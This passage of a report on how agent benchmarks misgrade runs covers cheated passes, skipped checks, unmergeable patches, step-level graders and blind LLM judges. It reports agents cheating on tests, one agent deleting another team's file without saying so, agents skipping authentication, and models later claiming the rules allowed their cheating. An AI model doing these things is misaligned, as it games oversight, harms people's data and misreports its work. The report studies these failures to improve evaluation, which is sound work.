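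The 0.3% is lower partly because that audit counted failed runs as well. But even as a share of all runs, cheated passes made up about 15% under Kouremetis's ordinary instructions, or about 50 times the audit's figure. The rest of the difference must come from the models, what they could access, what each auditor called cheating, or how well the auditors detected it. Instructions also affected the rate of cheating, which fell from 33.0% to 8.5% overall when Kouremetis listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. However, four models cheated more under a prompt that forbade it.

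The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts attempts to cheat, whether or not they lead to a pass. These include any action outside a task's scope or against its explicit rules that an agent uses as a shortcut to the goal. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports AISI's rates over 475 cybersecurity runs per model: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was about 40% higher than Opus 4.7's, whereas in the SWE-bench Pro audit its violation rate was nearly three times Opus 4.7's.

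The most recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, and each variant is run five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

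InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports the share of runs in which AI agents cheated. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, and 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The rate was 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

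These figures vary so much between models that an evaluator can't apply one correction to all of them. The same leaky benchmark could barely change GPT-6.2 Astra's score and greatly inflate Gemini 3.8 Flash's. The figures don't measure what share of a model's benchmark passes are unearned, because Gray Swan chose scenarios to measure cheating, and an ordinary benchmark may offer more or fewer opportunities to cheat. Deleting the file would also be a serious fault in a real company, even if no benchmark score depended on it.

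### Passing runs that skipped a required check

An agent can get a pass it shouldn't have without cheating if it skips a check that the policy requires but still ends in the right state, as in the kettle refund. In *Near-Miss*, Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) found this in 8 to 17% of the cases in which an agent changed the database, depending on the model.

*PolicyGuide* used a version of the same measure to get its higher rates for a GPT-5.4 agent in airline and retail runs. That measure covers only lookups that should precede a change. Telecom support has longer procedures. The agent must identify the customer, diagnose the fault before trying to fix it, get consent, apply corrections in the right order and confirm that they worked. Two *PolicyGuide* researchers wrote a separate list of ordered checks for these procedures. The agent's passing runs satisfied 86.4% of the applicable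 checks, but only 35.4% of those runs satisfied all of them. Of 160 runs, about half passed the benchmark, and 17.5% passed and followed the whole procedure.

Most of the gap between 86.4% and 35.4% arises because the first figure counts individual checks and the second counts whole runs. If each check has an 86.4% chance of success and lapses are independent, a run with seven checks satisfies all of them about 36% of the time. So "two thirds of passing runs broke the procedure" and "agents followed the procedure 86% of the time" can describe the same runs. Which figure is more useful depends on how serious a lapse is. Skipping an identity check may be unacceptable every time, but skipping a final confirmation when the phone is already working is probably acceptable.

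### Passing code that maintainers would not merge

Maintainers of a software project require more than passing tests before they merge a patch, a proposed code change, into the main version. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied this in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents, 265 of which had passed the tests. They accepted each patch or requested changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

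Maintainers disagree with one another and with their own past decisions, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so that 100% means maintainers accept the model's patches as often as the human ones. On average, the merge rate was 35 percentage points below the test pass rate before this adjustment and 24 points below after it. These gaps imply that maintainers would merge about 40% of the agents' passing patches, compared with 68% of the human ones.

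Whether the rejected patches are false passes depends on what the score should measure. Some didn't fix the reported problem or broke other code, and these are false passes on any reasonable definition. Others were verbose or ignored the project's conventions but may well have fixed the bug, so they are false passes only if someone takes the score to predict acceptance. Maintainers' taste doesn't fully explain the gap between test scores and acceptance, though. METR also counted the patches that maintainers judged to be at least 80% of the way to acceptable. About 85% of the human patches met that standard, and the agents' adjusted scores were again roughly half their test scores.

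The agents had one attempt at each patch, whereas human developers usually revise theirs after feedback. But METR also told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. METR presents the result as a warning about interpreting scores and expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest models in the study, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are more than a year old, and OpenAI has since dropped SWE-bench Verified for reasons given in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

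### Failures that should have been passes

False failures get less attention than false passes, perhaps because people rarely suspect an agent of faking a failure. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) audited 150 runs that benchmarks had marked as failures, all by agents that operate a browser or desktop through the screen. GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet independently read each run with its screenshots. Two groups of people then reviewed all 74 runs on which the models disagreed and 30 of the runs on which they agreed.

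Of the 150 failures, 23 (15.3%) were wrong, with a 95% interval from 10.4% to 22.0%. In 16 of them the agent had done the task and the grader rejected it. In the other 7 the task was broken, so no agent could have passed.

| Benchmark | Failures audited | Success rejected | Broken task | Unclear |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OSWorld (desktop) | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena (websites) | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
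| VisualWebArena (websites with images) | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena (office workflows) | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench (open web) | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

The errors follow from how each benchmark grades. WebArena compares answers with approved text, and it marked an agent wrong for a correct list of five book recommendations. OSWorld inspects the final state of the machine and sometimes rejects valid solutions that its designers hadn't anticipated. One of its tasks asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. AssistantBench depends on the live web, where agents ran into search errors and CAPTCHAs. WorkArena checks specific database fields and had no detected errors, although 24 runs are too few to rule out an error rate of up to about 14%.

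The two kinds of error need different corrections. If an agent did the task and the grader rejected it, the run should count as a pass. If the task is broken, the evaluator should remove it, because nobody knows whether the agent would have succeeded. Counting only the 16 rejected successes, w is 10.7%, so an agent with a reported pass rate of 60% would gain about 4 points. This estimate is rough because Dong and colleagues took similar numbers of runs from four of the benchmarks, regardless of how often agents fail on them. Their audit also contains no passing runs, so it can't show whether the scores are too low overall. If 7% of that agent's passes were false, they would cancel the gain.

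Dong and colleagues drew the 93 web and office runs from a public collection of 1,302 trajectories that experts had reviewed. Across the whole collection, rule-based graders also tended to count fewer successes than the experts did.

Software tests can be too strict in the same way. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers write the tests in a pull request (a proposed change with its discussion) to validate one particular change. Such tests may reject a different solution that also fixes the problem. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample, where maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. People had already screened SWE-bench Verified for overly strict tests, so less carefully vetted benchmarks could reject valid solutions more often.

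### How small errors halve a reliability score

Some false fails come mostly from parts of the test other than the grader. Kirgis and colleagues read logs from the airline tasks in τ-bench and found that the reported scores understated frontier agents' pass^5, the chance of succeeding in all five attempts, by nearly half. Errors and ambiguities in the tasks caused the understatement. The analysis also looked for mistakes by the simulated customer.

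An error of that size doesn't require that half the runs have a wrong verdict. Suppose an agent would handle every customer correctly, but some accident of the test, such as the simulated customer giving the wrong date, makes a fraction q of runs fail independently. The measured pass^k is then

(1 − q)^k

With q = 13%, the average pass rate is 87% and pass^5 is 0.87⁵, or about 50%, when both should be 100%. If the 13% failure rate came instead from wrong gold annotations, the affected tasks would always fail and the others would always pass, so pass^5 would be 87%. Errors that vary from run to run therefore lower a reliability score much more than errors that always affect the same tasks.

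An evaluator can't tell from the scores alone whether the agent or the simulated customer is inconsistent, but the logs can show which, because they contain what the customer said. Kirgis and colleagues also list cases in which a single grading fault lowered a model's score. A scoring bug in METR's HCAST benchmark understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by 16%, and overly narrow ranges of acceptable answers in CORE-Bench understated Claude Opus 4.5's by 17%.

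### What reading the logs costs, and where it errs

Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading logs costs far less than running more evaluations. The runs already exist, and evaluators can check the same log for shortcuts, broken tools and dangerous actions. More runs would reduce the statistical uncertainty around a score, but if the grader accepts a shortcut every time, they would only make the wrong score more precise.

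Checking runs still takes a lot of work. Luo and colleagues' pipeline has at least two language models read every passing run, so their 3,810 runs required 7,620 readings before any arbitration. METR paid maintainers by the hour. In the computer-use audit, the two language models disagreed about the verdict or the type of failure in almost half the runs, so people had to review 104 of the 150. Reading a random sample would save money and is enough to estimate how often a common error occurs, but it can easily miss a rare one. If 1% of passes are unearned, a random sample of 100 passes has a 37% chance of containing none of them.

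Kirgis and colleagues recommend deciding what the analysis is for before starting. Someone looking for agents that delete databases can tolerate many false alarms, because a person can quickly check each one and a missed case would be serious. To correct a published score, however, one needs to know the rates of both false alarms and missed cases. A judge that wrongly flags 3% of good passes would report 3% unearned passes on a benchmark that has none. Many of the violation rates that Luo and colleagues found outside SWE-bench Pro are about that size, so a small change in the judge could remove or double them.

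Intent is even harder to judge. Telling whether an agent found a solution by accident or went looking for it can depend on one line of its reasoning, and some logs don't include the reasoning. Asking the agent afterwards doesn't settle the question. When AISI asked models that had attempted to cheat about what they had done, they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often said that the rules allowed it, and in some cases they may have genuinely misunderstood the rules.

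## Grading the steps of a run, and what that gets wrong

A grader that reads the steps can catch the kettle refund, but someone has to decide which steps a run should contain. Researchers faced an easier version of this problem in mathematics, where language models write out solutions line by line and sometimes reach the right answer through wrong reasoning.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained models on grade-school math problems. Some models learned only from whether the final answer was right, and others from human-written reasoning or human labels on each step. Their final-answer error rates were similar, at 23.5% with outcome feedback and 22.3% with process feedback. But among solutions with correct answers, 12.4% of those from the best model trained directly on final answers had a wrong step, compared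 with 3.8% for the best process-based method.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) moved to harder problems and collected 800,000 human labels on individual steps. The researchers trained one model to score steps and another to predict whether the final answer was correct, then had each pick the best of many candidate solutions. On recent exam questions, the step scorer's picks were right 72.9% of the time and the outcome scorer's 63.8%. The two models were trained on different data, but step labels also did better in a smaller experiment that used identical solutions.

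People can usually tell whether a line of mathematics is correct, but an agent's action is harder to judge because the agent often has to explore before it knows what will work. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), developers of step scorers for agents have to estimate whether an action was correct from how the run turned out. That brings back the problem step grading was meant to solve. If nearly all orders in the training runs are eligible, skipping the eligibility check almost never ends badly, and a scorer trained this way would learn to treat skipping it as correct.

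### Comparing a run with a reference path

The most direct step check takes the run's tool calls and an approved list of calls, and measures how well they match. *AuditKIT* (2026), an evaluation toolkit, pairs each call in the run with at most one call in the reference, and finds as many pairs as possible. The evaluator chooses whether a pair needs only the same tool name or matching arguments too. With M pairs, P calls in the run and R calls in the reference,

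precision = M / P and coverage = M / R

(The toolkit's own name for coverage is "recall", but it is a different quantity from a grader's recall of defects.)

Suppose the reference for the kettle refund has three calls: open the order, check eligibility and issue the refund. The agent that skipped the check made only the other two, so its precision is 100% and its coverage is 67%. A more careful agent looks up the customer's account and reads the policy before making all three reference calls, so its precision is 60% and its coverage is 100%. F1, the harmonic mean usually used to combine the two figures, is 0.80 for the agent that skipped the check and 0.75 for the careful one. The formula gives the mandatory check no more weight than any other call.

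Evaluators can list several approved routes, but they still have to think of each one. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) instead builds the reference from agents' passing runs. It merges passing runs on the same SWE-bench Verified task into a branching graph, then scores other runs by how closely they follow the graph and how sensibly they move between exploring, editing and testing. Of 1,136 passing runs, 122 (10.7%) scored low enough to count as a "Lucky Pass".

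That figure is not an error rate for the benchmark. Sahoo and colleagues classified 41 of the 122 as partial fixes that passed weak tests, so those are false passes. They classified another 42 as working patches reached by repeated trial and error, which a user may not mind. The 15 they classified as valid solutions with an unusual approach show that even a merged reference penalises some good runs. A merged reference also includes any mistakes that the outcome check missed in the runs it was built from. If every merged run skipped the eligibility check, skipping it would become part of the approved path.

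### Rules over tool calls

A rule checks one requirement and ignores the rest of the run. It takes the tool calls, their arguments and often the state of the database, and returns yes or no. It can require a lookup before a change or forbid a refund above the price paid. If the rule misstates the policy, it can grade runs incorrectly.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, wrote rules for τ²-bench's airline tasks and used them to block bad calls before they ran. They counted a block as correct if the benchmark's approved path also avoided that call.

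| Rule | Calls blocked | Correct blocks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cancel only eligible reservations | 161 | 161 (100%) |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 (78%) |
| Follow the baggage allowance | 42 | 2 (5%) |
| Respect the basic economy restrictions | 18 | 15 (83%) |
| Never change the number of passengers | 9 | 9 (100%) |

The baggage rule was wrong 40 times out of 42. The other figures may be too favourable, because a call can be legitimate without being on the approved path, and the audit didn't count violations the rules missed. In the retail domain, a coding error made the rules block agents that were retrying after correcting a mistake.

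A rule also detects only the kind of error it covers. *PolicyGuide* searched passing telecom runs from three systems for changes made without an earlier lookup and found none. It cautions that this doesn't establish that the systems followed the procedure equally well.

A run can satisfy every rule and still break the policy, which *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes as a general weakness of checking steps one at a time. If a shop required a manager's approval for refunds above $100, an agent could pay out $150 as two refunds of $75, and both would pass a limit on each call. Other violations depend on facts that the log doesn't contain. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) gives the example of sharing a document when nothing in the agent's context shows who the recipient is. Checking that case requires access to the organisation's records.

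### Rules taken from the agent's own prompt

An agent's prompt often already contains dozens of rules. AgentPex, the tool presented in *Willful Disobedience*, uses a language model to turn them into a checklist. It prompts the model separately for rules about replies, the order of actions, forbidden pairs of tool calls, and the arguments passed to tools, and instructs it to extract only what the text explicitly states. For the τ²-bench airline agent, the model produced 68 rules about replies and 36 about the order of actions.

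AgentPex also predicts which tool calls a correct run would make for this customer and what final state it would reach. Seven LLM judges compare the run with these lists and predictions, and each gives a score out of 100. The overall score is a weighted average, capped at the lowest score from the judges that AgentPex treats as critical. Grading a run costs about two cents.

The AgentPex evaluation covered 424 τ²-bench runs by three models that are now old. Of the 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with perfect reward, 48 (83%) broke at least one rule, but nearly all of those 48 broke the same trivial one, which tells the agent not to write to the customer and call a tool in the same message. Claude broke that rule in 128 of its 140 runs. The 10 perfect-reward runs that broke no rules must be among the other 12, so at most two of the 48 broke only other rules.

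Other breaches are harder to classify. Claude did arithmetic in its replies 11 times, even though the prompt required it to use a calculator tool. The customer isn't harmed if the result is right, but a wrong result could easily go unnoticed. Seven breaches by o4-mini were clearly serious because it changed accounts without authenticating the customer.

| Model | Wrote to the customer while calling a tool | Skipped authentication | Score for order of actions | Overall score |
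|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 449 | 0 | 59.2 | 57.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 29 | 0 | 63.7 | 62.6 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 7 | 80.6 | 62.9 |

The only model that skipped authentication has the best score in both columns. AgentPex's judges distinguish degrees of severity, but hundreds of small breaches still lowered scores more than seven grave ones did. Overlapping rules make this worse because the extraction step can file the ban on simultaneous messages under both replies and order of actions, and then two judges deduct points for the same act. A company choosing a support agent would learn more from the count of skipped authentications than from either score.

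The extraction held up in a small check. Annotators reviewed 13 violations that AgentPex had flagged in telecom replies and found no false alarms, but with so few checked, as many as a quarter of such flags could still be wrong. One of ten extracted rules had lost the condition under which it applied. The predicted tool calls deserve more suspicion than the extracted rules because they amount to a reference path that no person has approved.

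### Scores for every step

A language model can also grade each step without a checklist, using the task and the full run. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on 1,000 runs in which experts had labelled all 8,509 steps as correct, neutral or wrong. "Neutral" covers reasonable exploration that doesn't advance the task, such as opening a valid web address that returns an error. Steps that depend on an earlier mistake also count as wrong until the agent corrects that mistake.

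Two experts agreed on 89.1% of the steps, with a kappa of 0.767. The best of 20 models, a version of Gemini 3 Flash, matched the final labels on 81.6% of steps. It identified the first wrong step, or correctly found none, in only 65.8% of runs. Models tended to call steps correct, and they had the most trouble with neutral steps, whose value often becomes clear only later. Mohammadi's step judge did far better on planted faults, but it had a written procedure to check against.

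*OpenClawBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite bias in models asked whether a whole run contained an anomaly, such as an ignored error. Models not trained for this task flagged 42–50% of runs in a test set where only 14.8% were labelled as containing one. Even if they had caught every labelled run, about two thirds of their flags would have been wrong. A smaller model that Liu and colleagues trained for the task flagged 18.2% of runs and caught 81% of the labelled ones, so about two thirds of its flags were correct. Whether a model is too lenient or too strict seems to depend heavily on the question and on its training.

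An evaluator also has to combine the step scores into one score for the run. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that each step was correct. If every step gets 97%, a run of five steps scores 86% and a run of twenty scores 54%, so each extra lookup lowers an agent's score. The share of correct steps can also mislead. In Fan and colleagues' data, the model with the lowest success rate had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it gave up early and had less time to make mistakes.

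Step scores worked better alongside outcome judgments than on their own. When Fan and colleagues selected one of eight attempts at each research question, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking reached 56.6% accuracy using outcome judgments alone, 54.7% using the share of correct steps, and 64.2% using both. Training an agent to maximise such scores is riskier. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that agents can learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes.

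### When the path matters

Anthropic advises against grading exact sequences of tool calls and says more broadly that it is often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". The same guidance describes how Claude Opus 4.5 failed a τ²-bench flight-booking task after finding a policy loophole that gave the customer a better result. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* also advises against enforcing a rigid tool sequence on complex tasks, and suggests asking an LLM judge whether the agent's steps solved the problem safely.

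Users mostly want results, and good steps don't guarantee them. In *GISAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on geographic data, agents carried out 68–83% of the required operations but solved only 12–33% of the tasks. A team that tracked only the operations would think its agent was nearly ready.

These are good reasons not to prescribe searches, lookups or the order of independent steps. If the agent gets the same information another way, nobody is worse off. But these reasons are much weaker when a step protects someone. If an agent skips authentication, the database looks the same whether the caller owns the account or has stolen the owner's details. A customer who would have agreed to a change still had a right to be asked. Some harm is also over before the run ends, as with the temporary permissions in Wang and colleagues' blockchain tests.

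If all of these are called outcomes, the disagreement is partly about words, but the grader would still need the log to find them. Anthropic's own sample refund test requires a call that verifies the customer's identity, so in practice Anthropic advises leaving the path open except at a few points.

### Policies with more than one reading

Choosing those points requires a policy that settles what the agent must do. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, audited the airline and retail policies in τ²-bench for clauses that a competent agent could defensibly read in more than one way. The audit found 15 such clauses in the airline policy and 2 in the retail policy. The retail clauses were harmless because the tools reject the disputed actions, but the airline clauses affected 7 of the 50 tasks.

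One clause lets the agent offer a certificate to a customer who complains about a delay, "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". An agent can read the change or cancellation as a condition for the certificate, or as a description of the usual case. In the approved answers, the customer gets the certificate even without a change or cancellation. Agents generally read it as a condition, and they passed one of 24 runs on the two tasks that depend on this clause.

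Another gap concerns basic economy tickets. The airline forbids changes to their flights but allows cabin upgrades, and the policy doesn't settle whether an agent may upgrade a ticket and then change the flight. τ³-bench, a later revision, permits this in one task and forbids it in another. Its maintainers changed the instructions for the individual tasks but not the policy, so anyone writing a new test case will face the same question.

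Cao ran three models four times on each task. Together, the models passed 37% of runs on the affected tasks and 51% on the others. GPT-5 had by far the largest gap, at 32% on the affected tasks and 65% on the others, while the other two models each scored about 5 points lower on the affected tasks. Cao argues that if the affected tasks were just harder, the strongest model's pass rate should have dropped the least.

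But the gap is probably inflated, because Cao confirmed the loopholes on tasks where at least one run had failed, while the comparison group could include tasks that every run passed. Seven tasks is also a very small sample. The contradictory answers in τ³-bench are better evidence, because they don't depend on which tasks went into the comparison.

A stricter step check would not help here. A model that extracts a rule from an ambiguous clause has to pick one reading, and the rule will fail every agent that picked the other. Cao recommends clarifying the policy before anyone writes gold annotations, and accepting several outcomes where the policy leaves the choice open.

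### A rule set for the kettle refund

The shop's policy has a gap of this kind, because an agent could reasonably count reading the delivery date in the order record as an eligibility check. But accepting that would also mean passing the original kettle refund. That agent opened the order too, and its tool calls would look the same whether it had compared the date with the 30-day limit or ignored it. The shop therefore decides that only the eligibility tool counts, and adds this to the agent's instructions so that no agent fails for breaking an unstated rule.

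The shop then needs two rules:

1. For every successful refund r, the log contains an earlier successful eligibility check e with order(e) = order(r) and result(e) = "eligible".
2. For every order, all refunds together come to no more than the customer paid.

Without the second rule, one eligibility check would cover any number of refunds. The table compares the rules with a reference path that requires the same three tool names in the same order: open the order, check eligibility, refund.

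| What the agent does | Two rules | Reference path |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the order, refunds | Fail | Fail |
| Opens the order, checks, refunds | Pass | Pass |
| Checks, opens the order, reads the policy, refunds | Pass | Fail |
| Opens the order, checks, gets a timeout, checks again, refunds | Pass | Fail |
| Opens the order, refunds, then checks | Fail | Fail |
| Opens order 1182, checks order 1128, refunds order 1182 | Fail | Pass |
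| Opens the order, checks, gets "not eligible", refunds anyway | Fail | Pass |

Comparing runs to the reference path misgrades four of the seven, with two false passes and two false failures. Comparing arguments as well would catch the mistyped order number, but not the refund that went ahead after a refusal, because the agent's calls in that run match the approved ones exactly. The rule catches that refund because it checks the tool's result.

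An agent that refuses every customer breaks neither rule, so the shop keeps its outcome check and passes a run only if it follows both rules and passes that check. *EnvFactory* (2026), which trains agents to use tools, instead adds a path score to a final-state score. With such a sum, a correct database could make up for a missing eligibility check.

The shop's staff should read a sample of the runs the two rules flag before using them to fail any run, since Reddy and colleagues' baggage rule probably looked sensible on paper too. The rules don't restrict anything else the agent does, including extra lookups, retries and the wording of its reply. They won't catch the agent promising a customer a voucher that the shop doesn't offer, so the shop will need a person or an LLM judge to read what the agent wrote.

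## What an LLM judge misses because of what it is shown and asked

Suppose the shop wants an LLM judge to catch the agent promising vouchers that the shop doesn't offer. The judge could miss a false promise because its input leaves out the list of real vouchers. It could also miss one if it has the list but its scoring form covers only politeness and the refund amount. Even with the list and a direct question about promises, it could still pass the reply.

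These failures look the same on a dashboard but need different repairs. The shop can tell them apart by changing one thing at a time. If the judge flags the voucher once the list is in its input, the problem was missing evidence. If it flags the voucher once the form includes a question about promises, the problem was the rubric, the criteria the judge scores against. If it still passes the reply with both changes in place, it is misjudging what it was given, and a better model is worth trying.

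### Evidence that never reached the judge

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) measured the effect of missing evidence by giving the same judges the same texts with and without the source material. In one case, a user asked what it typically costs to add a storey to a home. The system found three passages and replied that they didn't answer the question, although one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only the reply found no error in three attempts. When the same judge also saw the passages, it flagged the reply.

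Kumar and colleagues tested LLM judges on 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims that a judge flags and the share of supported claims that it accepts, so guessing scores 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The document also reduced false alarms on supported claims from 43% to 15%, so a judge without the evidence rejects good work as well as missing errors.

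Paying more for the judge didn't close the gap. Claude Opus 4.8 costs 10 to 17 times as much per token as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but without the document the three judges' scores differed by at most 0.022. This fits the argument about reply-only graders, although a judge can sometimes make up for a missing document with general knowledge. Three models are too few to show how much such knowledge could help.

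On another dataset, the effect of showing the judge the source material depended on how the researchers matched the errors it reported to the errors people had marked. With the source material, the judge found 26 percentage points more of the marked errors under lenient matching but 3 points fewer under strict matching, and the smaller difference could be chance. The 1,100 claims are better evidence because they needed no matching.

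Giving a judge more material can also make it less accurate. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge of news summaries the original article, its balanced accuracy was 0.769. When they added a correct human-written summary, balanced accuracy fell to 0.618, and the share of correct sentences that the judge wrongly flagged rose from 31% to 70%. They suggest that the judge compared the two summaries and objected to anything the human one left out. On questions with a single right answer, however, a reference answer improved the judge's accuracy. A team that gives its judge the gold annotation should therefore consider whether other answers would also be acceptable, as they often are in agent tasks.

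Long agent logs cause a less obvious version of the problem, because software often shortens them before a model reads them. Im tested safeguards in which a small model checked each database change before the agent made it. That model read a digest of the last 20 messages, each cut to 800 characters, or of the last 8 if the digest grew too long. In one retail run, the order's status came at character 950 of a tool result, so the checker never saw it. The checker repeatedly objected that nothing confirmed the status, and the safeguard blocked a legitimate change. In another run, the digest left out the messages in which the customer proved their identity.

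Nearly 60% of the retail tool results were longer than 800 characters. Im found no significant reduction in forbidden changes from the safeguards. Truncation may explain only part of that result, because Im traced the problem in just two runs. The problem was not visible in the complete log because only the checker's copy was truncated. Im later found similar truncation in the human annotators' packets and fixed it before they began labelling.

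### Acting on a blind judge's feedback

Some systems have the model revise its work in response to a judge's complaints. Kumar and colleagues tested this on three kinds of task. The largest test used 1,080 responses to instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit. A judge reviewed each response, the model that had written it revised it once, and the program counted how many of the 1,664 requirements the revised responses met. In the table, the blind judge lacks the instruction, the background facts or the arithmetic problem, depending on the task.

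| What the model received | Requirements satisfied | Factual questions correct | Arithmetic problems correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing (first draft) | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Complaints from a blind judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Only an instruction to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Complaints from a judge with the missing material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| A program's report of what had failed | 90% | 81% | 91% |

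In the instruction test, the model fixed 90 requirements and broke 331 when it revised in response to the blind judge's complaints. When it was only told to revise, it fixed 98 and broke 56. The complaints therefore didn't help the model fix more errors, but they led it to break about six times as many requirements that it had already met. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of the 331 broken requirements. It hadn't mentioned the other 146, which the model broke while changing something else.

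On a subset of 300 responses, the share of satisfied requirements fell from 85% to 73% after one round of blind feedback and to 68% after three.

The blind judge in this test saw the response without any of the instruction, which made its job unusually hard. In practice, a judge is more likely to have the user's request but not the developer's hidden instructions. Kumar and colleagues tested a similar case by removing only the checkable requirements from the request. Acting on that judge's complaints still lowered the share of satisfied requirements by 8 percentage points, and two repeats gave almost the same figure.

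Results on the other tasks were more mixed. On factual questions, the blind judge did about as much harm as a bare instruction to revise. On arithmetic, the bare instruction was much worse than the judge, because the model changed many correct solutions. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model can reread an instruction to check its work, but has nothing similar to consult after solving an arithmetic problem. Leaving the first draft alone was better than either kind of revision.

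The choice of judge also mattered more here than in the claim-checking test. The judge in the table is Gemini 2.5 Flash. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, blind feedback still lowered the score on all three tasks, but feedback based on the missing material raised it by 7 points on instructions, 16 on factual questions and 6 on arithmetic. Gemini's feedback based on the missing material raised the score on factual questions by only about 1 point. Useful feedback therefore required both the missing material and a judge that used it well.

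Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 testable predictions before running the relevant experiments. Of the 81 they tested, 50 went in the predicted direction, 18 went in the opposite direction, and 32 met the bar the researchers had set. The successful predictions were mostly simple comparisons, such as a judge with evidence against one without it. Most of the numerical predictions, which came from a theory of control systems, failed. The researchers kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't yet confirm when the predictions were made.

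### A rubric with no place for the defect

A judge with all the evidence can still produce a useless score if nobody asks it about the defect. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) points out that an evaluator can't apply a criterion that isn't in its rubric. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a clear case in an agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand.

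The test conversations ran for five to nine customer turns. An LLM judge marked each one pass or fail for intent, brand voice and personalization, and could add a note about a suspected bug. Human reviewers then read the full transcripts and the tool calls. In one batch, the automated system caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems the reviewers found (22%, with a 95% interval from 6% to 55%). In a batch of 100 conversations, it flagged none of the 23 defects the reviewers confirmed.

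The judge's form had no category for half of the 30 problem patterns the reviewers identified. The missing ones included wrong items in the cart, orders the agent placed without clear confirmation, and allergies a customer mentioned halfway through the conversation. In one test, a customer who had just remembered a dairy allergy told the agent to confirm the order anyway, and the judge recorded its verdict under brand voice.

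In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs. According to a keyword search, 114 of them described a problem with the cart or with confirming the order, and 113 of those appeared under brand voice. Someone looking at the scores would have thought the agent needed a better tone.

The judge's scores couldn't have stopped a release, because the release gate used neither its scores nor its notes. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule, and it passed all 220 conversations. In an older set of 381 conversations, it failed 121, and in each of those the agent had given no response.

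Neither the 0 of 23 nor the 2 of 9 measures how often the judge recognised a defect. The 0 of 23 resulted from the software around the judge. The gate discarded the judge's scores, so even a perfect judge would have produced the same result. Zhang and colleagues attribute the 2 catches out of 9 to the gate, but the 31 conversations in that batch seem to be among the 100 in which the gate failed none. Those catches more likely came from a separate log that records low scores.

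The judge's notes are more informative on that question, and Zhang and colleagues take them as evidence that the judge often saw the defects. But it wrote notes on 57% of the conversations. Two people independently labelled 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and between them they flagged 20% of the conversations. If that rate holds for all 220 conversations, at most about a third of the notes were on conversations with a defect. The annotators probably missed some defects, so the share could be higher, but a gate that acted on every note would have held up more than half of all conversations.

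Zhang and colleagues propose adding the missing categories, letting them trigger a failure, and showing the judge how the cart changes between turns. They haven't tested these changes. Adding categories may help less than it seems, because the judge filed 121 of its 125 notes under brand voice, including both notes about knowledge or tools, which could have gone under intent. It may have used brand voice as a general category for complaints.

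The exact rates are unlikely to carry over to other agents, because the test program deliberately generated many of the situations that the judge handled badly, and a single analyst reviewed the batch with 23 defects. But any team can check whether its own rubric has a category for each serious defect, and whether a low score in that category has any effect.

A language model can help write the rubric, but it needs supervision. *The Coverage Selection Gap* found that models had more trouble choosing which criteria to keep than thinking of them. In the shop's case, a model might well suggest the criterion "promises no unauthorised compensation" and then drop it in favour of one about tone.

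### Misjudging what is in the input

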